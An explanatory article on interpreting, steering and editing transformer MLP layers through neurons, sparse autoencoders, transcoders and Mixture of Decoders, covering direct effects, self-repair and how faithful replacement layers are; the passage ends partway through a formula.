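# Editing and steering language models through interpretable MLP components

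## What an MLP layer computes, and what it means to edit or steer it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most current ones are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each position separately. The MLP layers hold most of a standard transformer's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) puts the share at two-thirds.

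Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, try to split MLP layers into components that a person can name. Some then try to control the model by turning a component up, removing it or rewriting its weights, and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the name suggests. A developer who wants to remove one behaviour would rather change the few parts responsible than retrain the whole model. It is far from clear that this works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that even a mechanism that experiments have confirmed may not give reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

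### From text to a prediction

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that many of these experiments use). The vector then passes up through the blocks. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the vector at the top is a plain sum:

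final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now standard view of this running vector as a "residual stream" that layers read from and write to.

The unembedding, at the top of the model, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the final vector with each row, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A dot product is large when two vectors point the same way, so each row acts as a template for its token. A last step turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities by making them positive and scaling them to sum to one. Real models also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which complicates the sum a little.

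### The layer as a sum over neurons

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Neuron number *i* has a vector kᵢ with which it reads the residual stream and a vector vᵢ that it writes back. If x is the residual stream at one position, the neuron's activation is a single number,

aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The classic choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

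MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The written vectors are the same for every input once training ends. Only the activations depend on the text.

Current models mostly use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron a second reading vector gᵢ and multiplied the two readings together:

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (kᵢ · x)

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. SwiGLU, the variant that uses Swish, lowered the model's log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.677 to 1.636 in a comparison that held parameters and computation equal. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

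With ReLU, an activation is never negative, so a neuron can only add its vector. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated neuron can also subtract its vector, because the product of its two readings is strongly negative when the gate reading is strongly positive and the other is strongly negative. The same neuron can therefore promote some tokens in one context and suppress them in another, so "turning it up" is ambiguous until the experimenter chooses a sign.

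### Keys and values

Geva and colleagues interpret the sum over neurons as a kind of memory lookup. Each kᵢ is a key that detects a pattern in the preceding text, and each vᵢ is a value that promotes the tokens likely to come next. In their illustration, a key detects phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and the matching value promotes "while".

They tested keys and values separately, on a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia text. For the keys, they sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted some pattern. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, most of the 25 passages for one neuron in layer 5 ended in the word "press".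 The upper layers had more patterns based on a topic, such as television shows.

The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each vᵢ by the unembedding to see which token it promoted most, then compared that token with the actual next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. In the lowest ten layers the two almost never matched. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times better than chance, though most neurons still had no match on this strict test. Some neurons fit the account well. One in layer 15 promotes "each", and 68% of its fifty strongest passages continued with "each".

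A layer's output is also typically a sum over hundreds of active neurons, so changing one neuron changes only one term. On a typical input, 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active, and in at least 68% of cases the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron.

### Why one neuron is seldom one concept

In the key-value reading, many keys match several unrelated patterns, which makes their neurons hard to use for precise edits. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the formula, the neuron adds a multiple of the same vᵢ whichever pattern activates it, so removing it to change how the model handles citations also removes its contribution to Korean.

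The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can give each concept one of these directions, but the concepts then interfere, because activating one looks like slightly activating others. This interference does little harm if each concept is rare, since two that interfere will seldom occur together.

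In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

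Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that neurons can be polysemantic without it, because the directions that represent concepts may be at right angles to each other but not line up with individual neurons. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some neurons may also seem to mix concepts because one word has several meanings. For example, a neuron that activates for both the lender and the riverside may be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activity across sentence pairs in nine models. They found that activity overlapped more when two sentences used the same word with different meanings than when they used different words with the same meaning.

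Polysemanticity has led much of the field to look for components other than single neurons. For example, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity and its computation, respectively, using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. But neurons can still be useful for understanding and controlling models. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that neurons and sparse autoencoder features scored in a similar range on a standard set of interpretability tests. A group of neurons can also have a clear function even when its individual members do not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, could control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects using about a hundred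 MLP neurons.

### Steering, ablation and weight edits

A component contributes its activation times the vector it writes, and an experimenter can change either one. Steering changes activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. A weight edit changes the stored numbers kᵢ, gᵢ or vᵢ, and lasts until someone reverses it. The two can have identical effects. For example, setting a neuron's activation to zero at every position gives exactly the same output as setting its vᵢ to zero. But an operator can apply steering to a single conversation or token and then switch it off, while a weight edit is part of the model and is included in any copy of it.

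Amplification multiplies a component's activation or fixes it at a high value to test what the component can make the model do. Ablation removes the component to test what depends on it. Zero-ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean-ablation, which Ait Hou and Hwa use, replaces the activation with its average over a body of text, because the rest of the network may rarely encounter a value of zero. Amplification and ablation can give different results, because a component may be able to force a behaviour that it normally has little to do with, and removing a component may have no effect if others do the same job.

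Two common techniques need no decomposition of the MLP layer, which makes them natural rivals:

- A difference-in-means vector comes from running the model on texts that show a concept and on neutral texts, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting the neutral average from the other. Adding a multiple of the result to the model's activations steers it towards the concept.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is an economical form of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it, giving W + BA. An MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has about 58.7 million entries. With an inner width of eight, B and A together have about 147,000.

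To say how far an intervention has moved a model, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before (p) and after (q):

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero when the intervention leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. If the model was certain of one token and the intervention cuts that token's probability to 95%, the divergence is about 0.05. If the probability falls to just below 1%, the divergence is about 5.

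Those two values are close to a real result. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's first choice is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial". Over 8,000 passages ending in "an", zero-ablating the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. When the researchers instead kept the six, along with four neurons that are active on a large share of all text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053. Removing any one of the six alone did almost no damage, so an experimenter who ablated them one at a time could have concluded that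 none of them mattered.

### Four questions for any intervention

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it was the right one. To judge an intervention, we also need to know whether the intended change occurred, what else changed, whether anyone predicted the effect before the test, and whether a simpler method did as well.

An edit's intended effect and its side effects should be considered together, because an edit that does nothing has no side effects. The RAVEL benchmark, which Ye and colleagues used, scores them separately. It edits one attribute of an entity, such as the continent Japan is in, and records how often that attribute changes (causality) and how often the others, such as the capital, stay the same (isolation). In one middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.985 for isolation and 0.002 for causality. Because the edits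 almost never changed the intended attribute, the high isolation score is little evidence that they were precise.

Predictions matter because people are good at finding patterns after the fact. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the texts that most strongly activated random directions in a network looked about as coherent as those for its trained neurons. Labels based on such texts are easy to write. A label deserves more trust if someone can use it to predict which tokens will become likelier when the component is amplified, and the model then behaves as predicted.

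A fair comparison with simpler methods has to match steering strength, since almost any vector will change a model's output if it is scaled up enough, often by making the text incoherent. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, compared steering methods, including difference-in-means vectors, at the same seven levels of KL divergence. They scored the generated text for both fluency and expression of the concept.

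## What the arithmetic predicts when one component is changed

The residual stream is a sum and each token's score is a dot product with it, so part of an intervention's effect can be calculated before running the altered model. Predictable control was one of the original reasons for splitting up these layers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) hoped that a good decomposition would let researchers change a network's behaviour "in predictable ways by changing the values of some features". The arithmetic is reliable for a component's direct contribution to the token scores, but it leaves out how the rest of the network responds, which can be most of the effect.

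### Learning features to use in place of neurons

Neurons come with the model, but researchers have to train a second network to find features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild a vector from a few active features. If y is an MLP layer's output at one token position, the SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc y + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns y into a much longer list of feature activations z. The function σ, often ReLU, keeps these from going negative and leaves most of them at zero. The second line, the decoder, produces an approximation ŷ of the original output. If dᵢ is column *i* of W_dec, then ŷ is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant. This has the same form as the sum over neurons, with dᵢ in place of vᵢ.

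Training minimises a loss with two main parts, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty on z)

The penalty is often the sum of the activations, known as the L1 norm. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some SAEs use a TopK rule instead, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter also chooses the number of features. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072. (Theirs rebuilt the neurons' activations instead of the layer's output, one step earlier in the computation.)

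An SAE describes what a layer wrote, but not how the layer got there from its input. A transcoder is meant to fill that gap. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) tested in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, it receives the MLP layer's input x and learns to produce the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

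A transcoder is a wider, sparser MLP layer that imitates the original. Each feature reads the residual stream with an encoder vector eᵢ and writes a decoder vector dᵢ back to it. These vectors show how features in different layers connect. A feature with activation z and decoder vector d adds z × (d · e′) to the input of a later feature with encoder vector e′, and only z depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar product to see which tokens activate a feature in GPT-2 small. For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish surnames. This calculation doesn't work for SAE features on either side of an MLP layer, because they are connected through many neurons whose response changes with the input.

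Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path around the features. Their skip transcoder computes

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The training loss is the mean squared error alone, since TopK already fixes the number of active features (32, 64 or 128 in the paper's experiments). With so few active, an ordinary transcoder can respond to a small change in x along only a few directions, while the real layer responds along many. Paulo and colleagues believe that the skip path handles most of this linear response and lets the features represent something more specific. Swapping a skip transcoder into Gemma-2-2B raised the model's loss by 0.53%, against 1.60% for an SAE. But the skip path also limits control, because the part of the output that comes through W_skip belongs to no feature and changing features cannot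 alter it.

### Changing a feature or a neuron

To change a feature, an experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, computes the activations z, alters one or more of them to get z′, and adds the difference to the layer's output:

Δ = W_dec(z′ − z)

The model then continues from the altered residual stream. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives this recipe. If only feature *i* changes, Δ is (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ. Ablating the feature adds −zᵢdᵢ, and multiplying its activation by five adds 4zᵢdᵢ. Because the recipe adds a difference instead of replacing the layer's output with the decoder's, the model runs exactly as before when z′ equals z, even though the decoder's output only approximates the layer's.

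For a neuron the difference is (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)vᵢ, with no approximation involved. A neuron also allows a permanent version of the same change, because

(c × aᵢ)vᵢ = aᵢ(c × vᵢ)

Multiplying the stored output vector by c has the same effect as multiplying the activation by c at every position of every input. In a gated neuron, scaling the reading vector kᵢ by c also has this effect, because the activation is proportional to kᵢ · x. Scaling gᵢ by c does not, because gᵢ · x passes through the nonlinear Swish function.

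The equivalence holds only for multiplication. Fixing an activation at 10 writes the same vector for every text, which rescaling cannot reproduce because an activation of zero stays zero when multiplied. A transcoder feature also has no column of its own in the model's weights. To make a ReLU transcoder's feature permanently c times as strong, an engineer would have to add a new ReLU neuron to the layer, with the feature's encoder vector and bias as its input weights and bias, and (c − 1)dᵢ as its output weights.

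### From a write vector to token probabilities

Before the unembedding, the model divides the final residual stream r by a measure of its size, S. In the common RMSNorm version, S is the square root of the average squared entry. Let u_t be the unembedding row for token t, with the normalisation layer's learned scaling factors folded in. Then

logit of t = (u_t · r) / S

Now suppose a component's activation goes from z to z′, and that nothing else in the network changes, including S. The vector r changes by (z′ − z)d, so

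change in logit of t = (z′ − z) × (d · u_t) / S

This is the component's direct effect. It doesn't depend on the component's layer, because every layer's output is added to the same sum. Both d and u_t are fixed after training, so a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary by d · u_t without running any text through the model. Hanna and Ameisen label a feature using the top and bottom of this kind of ranking, along with the texts that activate the feature most.

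Probabilities need one more step, because the tokens compete. If δ_t is the change in token t's logit, its new probability is

p′_t = p_t × exp(δ_t) / Σ p_s × exp(δ_s), summed over all tokens s

If δ_t is the change in a token's logit, the token becomes more likely only if exp(δ_t) is larger than the average of exp(δ) over all tokens, weighted by their old probabilities. A component can therefore raise a token's logit but leave its probability unchanged or lower it.

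For example, a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. An experimenter increases the activation of a component whose write vector adds 0, 2 and 1 to these logits.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit, direct effect only | Probability, direct effect only | Logit with later neuron | Probability with later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.491 |
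| B | 1 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.665 | 1.6 | 0.329 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.180 |

Counting only the direct effect, the probability of A falls from 0.665 to 0.245 and that of B rises from 0.245 to 0.665. C stays at 0.090 although its logit rises by 1, because the log of the softmax normalizer also rises by 1. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.42.

The last two columns add a neuron in a later layer. Its reading vector overlaps with the component's write vector, so its activation rises by 0.7 when the experimenter turns the component up. The neuron writes −2 to B's logit per unit of activation and nothing to the other logits, so it lowers B's logit by 1.4. B's probability still rises, but A remains the most likely token. C's probability doubles, although the direct forecast predicted no change.

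### Effects that pass through later layers

A single neuron changed the winner in this example, and a real model has thousands in every layer above the edited one. Researchers call the full change in the output the total effect, to distinguish it from the direct effect.

Hanna and Ameisen separated direct from indirect effects in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". They found that features for the upcoming noun were already active before the article. When a model had failed to predict "an", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. They then repeated the test with all other features frozen, leaving only the direct effect. The changes were much smaller, and multiplying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence had passed through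 other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". Someone who looked only at the accountant feature's write vector would have expected "accountant" to become more likely, but would have had little reason to expect the same of "an".

The arithmetic can be extended to such paths by multiplying the connection strengths along each route from the component to the output and adding up the routes. Hanna and Ameisen's method does this exactly, but for a simplified copy of the model that fixes the attention patterns and the sizes used in normalisation at their values for one input. In the real model, a change to an MLP layer can also alter which earlier tokens the attention layers draw on, an effect the simplified copy cannot show.

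### Normalisation

The direct-effect formula treats S as constant, but S depends on the residual stream, which the intervention has just changed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the correction. If S becomes S′, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. If the ablation also shrinks the residual stream by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the drop is more than a third smaller than expected, even though the outputs of the other components haven't changed.

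Rushing and Nanda tested this by ablating attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text, a method called resample ablation, shrank the residual stream on 91% of them. Across several models, they estimated that normalisation compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regarded this figure as a rough indication.

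### Self-repair

Normalisation is one part of a wider pattern called self-repair, in which ablating a component does less damage than its direct effect implies because other parts of the network change their contributions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named it *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated attention layer 18 of a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on a factual prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's top answer. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score, and lower it less after an ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the resilience.

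Rushing and Nanda define the amount of self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. In the three-token example, ablating the active component removes its direct effect of 2 on B, but B's logit falls only from 1.6 to 1, because the later neuron stops subtracting 1.4. Self-repair is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4. Rushing and Nanda call neurons like this one erasure neurons, and found them contributing to self-repair in the last MLP layer of several models. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. However, different neurons compensated on different prompts, and the amount of repair varied so much between tokens that they doubted there was a single simple explanation.

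Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one: the opposition is there all along, and ablation merely releases it. They gave four models statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing that signal, they reduced it in steps. A dose λ of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between its activations on a true statement and on the matching false one, and −1 swaps the two. If a later component switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Mostly they found a straight line:

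contribution of later component = constant + γλ

The line fitted 68 of the 81 later components tested. Of these, 52 had a negative slope γ, meaning they work against the signal in the intact model and do so less as it weakens. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. Changes in normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. This is much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the experiments differ. Swapping a signal does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

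This is good evidence for standing opposition on one task, at one token, among components that Ahmad and colleagues picked because their write vectors promote or suppress words about truth. We don't yet know whether it also explains the noisy repair that Rushing and Nanda saw across ordinary text. If it does, forecasts could improve, because some of the opposition is visible in the weights. Later components tended to have steeper slopes when their reading vectors aligned more closely with the main neuron's write vector (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This alignment indicates how strongly a component will respond, but not in which direction. The straight line also suggests that turning a component up would strengthen the opposition to it, but Ahmad and colleagues only tested weakening and reversing the signal.

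### The part that the features miss

No SAE or transcoder reproduces a layer perfectly. The real output is

MLP(x) = W_dec z + b_dec + ε(x)

where ε(x) is the reconstruction error. (A skip transcoder has the extra term W_skip x.) The patching formula leaves ε(x) in place, which protects the rest of the model's behaviour, but it also protects any part of the target concept that the features failed to capture. Suppose that a layer writes 3 units along a "French" direction, and the French feature accounts for 2 of them. Setting the feature to zero leaves 1 unit behind. The direct-effect formula still gives the right answer for the 2 units removed. The mistake would be to conclude that the layer no longer contributes anything French.

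Amplifying a component's activation also amplifies any part of dᵢ that points in an unrelated direction because training was imperfect.

### Activations outside their normal range

Even the direct effect, taken literally, suggests that strong steering works poorly. In the three-token example, tripling the strength of the change raises B's probability to 0.976, regardless of why the context favored A. C's probability peaks at 0.100 at about half strength and falls to 0.018 at triple strength.

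Normalisation limits how far an added vector can move the logits. As the vector grows, it makes up nearly all of the residual stream, and dividing by S cancels its length. The logits level off at values that depend only on the vector's direction. By then, the model's own information about the text makes up almost none of the sum.

Well before that point, later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Rushing and Nanda warn that models may then behave erratically, and that experimenters can easily misread this behavior as a meaningful mechanism. Shi and colleagues describe a test of published methods that use autoencoders to erase concepts. At a medium strength, between 44.7% and 100% of the altered activations had a length outside the normal range, depending on the autoencoder.

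Increasing the strength does not always make the outcome steadily worse. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scaled up the transcoder features that language models use when they store and retrieve facts about a user. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 normally recalled 84% of the facts. It recalled 74% with the features at three times their usual strength, 22% at five times, and 87% at ten times. No linear forecast could have produced this pattern. The 8-billion-parameter version improved slightly at every strength they tried. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) aims to provide a theory of how strength changes the next-token distribution, and notes that in practice people still choose the strength by ad hoc tuning.

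### Why a layer has many valid decompositions

The arithmetic assumes that someone has already chosen a component. It doesn't help with that choice, because it applies to any vector added to the residual stream, and a layer's output can be written as a sum of vectors in many ways. The neurons give one exact sum, and the singular vectors of the output matrix, a standard set of perpendicular directions, give another. Ahmad and colleagues use both. SAEs and transcoders have more features than the space has dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of their features describe the same output exactly, and training uses a sparsity penalty to pick one.

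The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses depend on the size of its dictionary, the set of features available. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as plain text. In a larger SAE, it became three features: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting.

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine features, an SAE can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one needs to be active. The L1 penalty is lower in the second case. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty is 2 for separate features and √2, or about 1.41, for a single combined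 feature. An experimenter who wants to remove "blue" then has to ablate three features, which would remove the shapes along with the colour.

Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine simpler ones by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. One feature for Einstein split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Direct effects add in the same way as vectors, so if the Einstein vector is roughly a sum of those parts, turning it up has the side effect of raising the tokens each part promotes. In a separate test, they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some duplicated existing features, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed some information entirely. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

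Even at a fixed size, the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same MLP layer, differing only in those weights. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors were close. Only 30% were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia-160M. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss function, which has many low points where training can settle. SAEs with the older design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, agreed more than those with TopK.

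Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model's vectors are sums of at most K features from some fixed set, and if the data contain a rich enough variety of combinations, then that set is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. Their theory also predicts that as SAEs grow, they recover the true features in order of how common those features are, and that a broad feature that splits eventually returns. They tested this on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features found at size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, and some broad features disappeared and then came back.

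These results conflict less than they seem to, because both sets of experiments found some features that recur and many that do not. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, starting from small ones that should hold the most common features, while Paulo and Belrose's 30% comes from a very large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. But Peng and colleagues worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and their guarantee depends on choosing the right level of sparsity. It does not yet justify treating one trained dictionary as the correct list of an MLP layer's parts when editing that layer.

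## Tests that replace an MLP layer with its interpretable parts

An MLP layer can be decomposed in many ways, but a decomposition can predict what an intervention will do only if it computes what the layer computes. The usual check is to replace the layer with the decomposition and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Decompositions have improved a great deal on this test since 2024, but the improvement has not yet made them better for steering. Many of the features in the most popular kind of decomposition are also close copies of neurons that the model already had.

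### The swap test

A language model's loss is the average of −log p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Dunefsky and colleagues measured a transcoder's faithfulness as

loss with the transcoder in place − loss of the original model

To judge the size of the difference, they also replaced the layer's output with its average over the dataset, which removes everything the layer does in response to particular text. Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the original layer, 3.50 with the averaged output, and 3.05 with a transcoder. The transcoder then preserves 90% of what the layer contributes to prediction.

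In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues ran this replacement test on transcoders and SAEs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using 3.2 million tokens of web text. At a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. The comparison slightly favoured transcoders, because the researchers used a learning rate tuned on transcoders for both. The two kinds of features were about equally easy to interpret. Without knowing which was which, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

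There is now better evidence that the difference between transcoders and SAEs is real. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP layers are sparse by construction, so every output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list. An SAE of the right size could in principle learn that list exactly. Its task is also easier, because its input is the output it has to reproduce, while a transcoder is given only the layer's input. Transcoders still scored better on every metric in every configuration.

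A replacement layer can fail badly on rare text while barely raising the average loss. If a behaviour appears at one token in 10,000, and the replacement raises the loss there by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. Someone who wants to edit that behaviour therefore needs to test the replacement on it directly. Dunefsky and colleagues did this with prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. They kept only the most relevant parts of one MLP layer and removed the rest. With fewer than 24 parts, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because that feature promoted all the two-digit endings about equally. The full transcoder did not quite match the original layer.

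Most swap tests also replace one layer at a time, and errors can accumulate when several replacements feed into each other. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports replacing all 32 MLP layers of FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, with transcoders at once. Over 512 prompts, the altered model produced images that were broadly the same as the original's, but not identical.

### Mixture of Decoders

A transcoder with 32 active features can only write combinations of 32 fixed vectors, while the layer it imitates combines thousands. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, argue that capturing all of a model's computation this way would probably take an "astronomical number of features". In their example, a transcoder has to represent addition as something like a lookup table, although the model may be applying a simple transformation to its representation of numbers.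 They propose using a few linear transformations at a time instead of a few vectors.

Mixture of Decoders (MxD), which Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, is a similar idea. It has a hidden layer h of the same width as the original MLP layer, in which all the neurons may be active. It also has tens of thousands of "experts", each of which is a matrix that turns h into an output. A gate picks a few experts for each token:

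α = TopK(Gx)

MxD(x) = α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + … + α_N W_N h

Here x is the layer's input, G is a trained matrix, and αₙ is the strength of expert n, which is zero for all but K experts.

Storing that many separate matrices would be impossible in practice. For Llama-3.2-3B, 86,000 experts would need 2.16 trillion numbers for one layer, hundreds of times more than the whole model. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build every expert from one shared matrix V and a short vector cₙ:

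Wₙ = diag(cₙ) V

The matrix diag(cₙ) has the entries of cₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it rescales each output entry separately. The whole layer then has about 604 million parameters, the same as a transcoder with 98,304 features.

This construction also explains why each expert keeps full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. If no entry of cₙ is zero, dividing by cₙ undoes the rescaling, so Wₙ has the same rank as V. For example, suppose the output has two entries and an expert has c = (2, 0.5). When Vh is (1, 4), the expert produces (2, 2), and when Vh is (3, 2), it produces (6, 1). This expert can reach any point in the plane, while a single transcoder feature can only move the output along one line. In the trained layers, the experts' ranks averaged 99% of the maximum.

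Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders to imitate MLP layers in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave MxDs and transcoders equal numbers of parameters, and skip transcoders slightly more. When these replaced the original layer, the model's loss was lower with MxDs than with transcoders or skip transcoders at every level of sparsity, in all four models. When few units were active, the MxDs' reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than the transcoders'. The loss with MxDs stayed nearly flat as the number of active experts fell.

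The difference shows in the generated text. Given the prompt "British Columbia takes in", the original Pythia-410M continued with "$1.5 billion from the sale of its oil and gas reserves". Replacing one MLP layer with an MxD produced the same continuation, while replacing it with a transcoder produced "the world".

But much of this accuracy may come from the part of the MxD that nobody has interpreted. Because all the experts share V, the layer simplifies to

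MxD(x) = (α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_N c_N) ⊙ (Vh)

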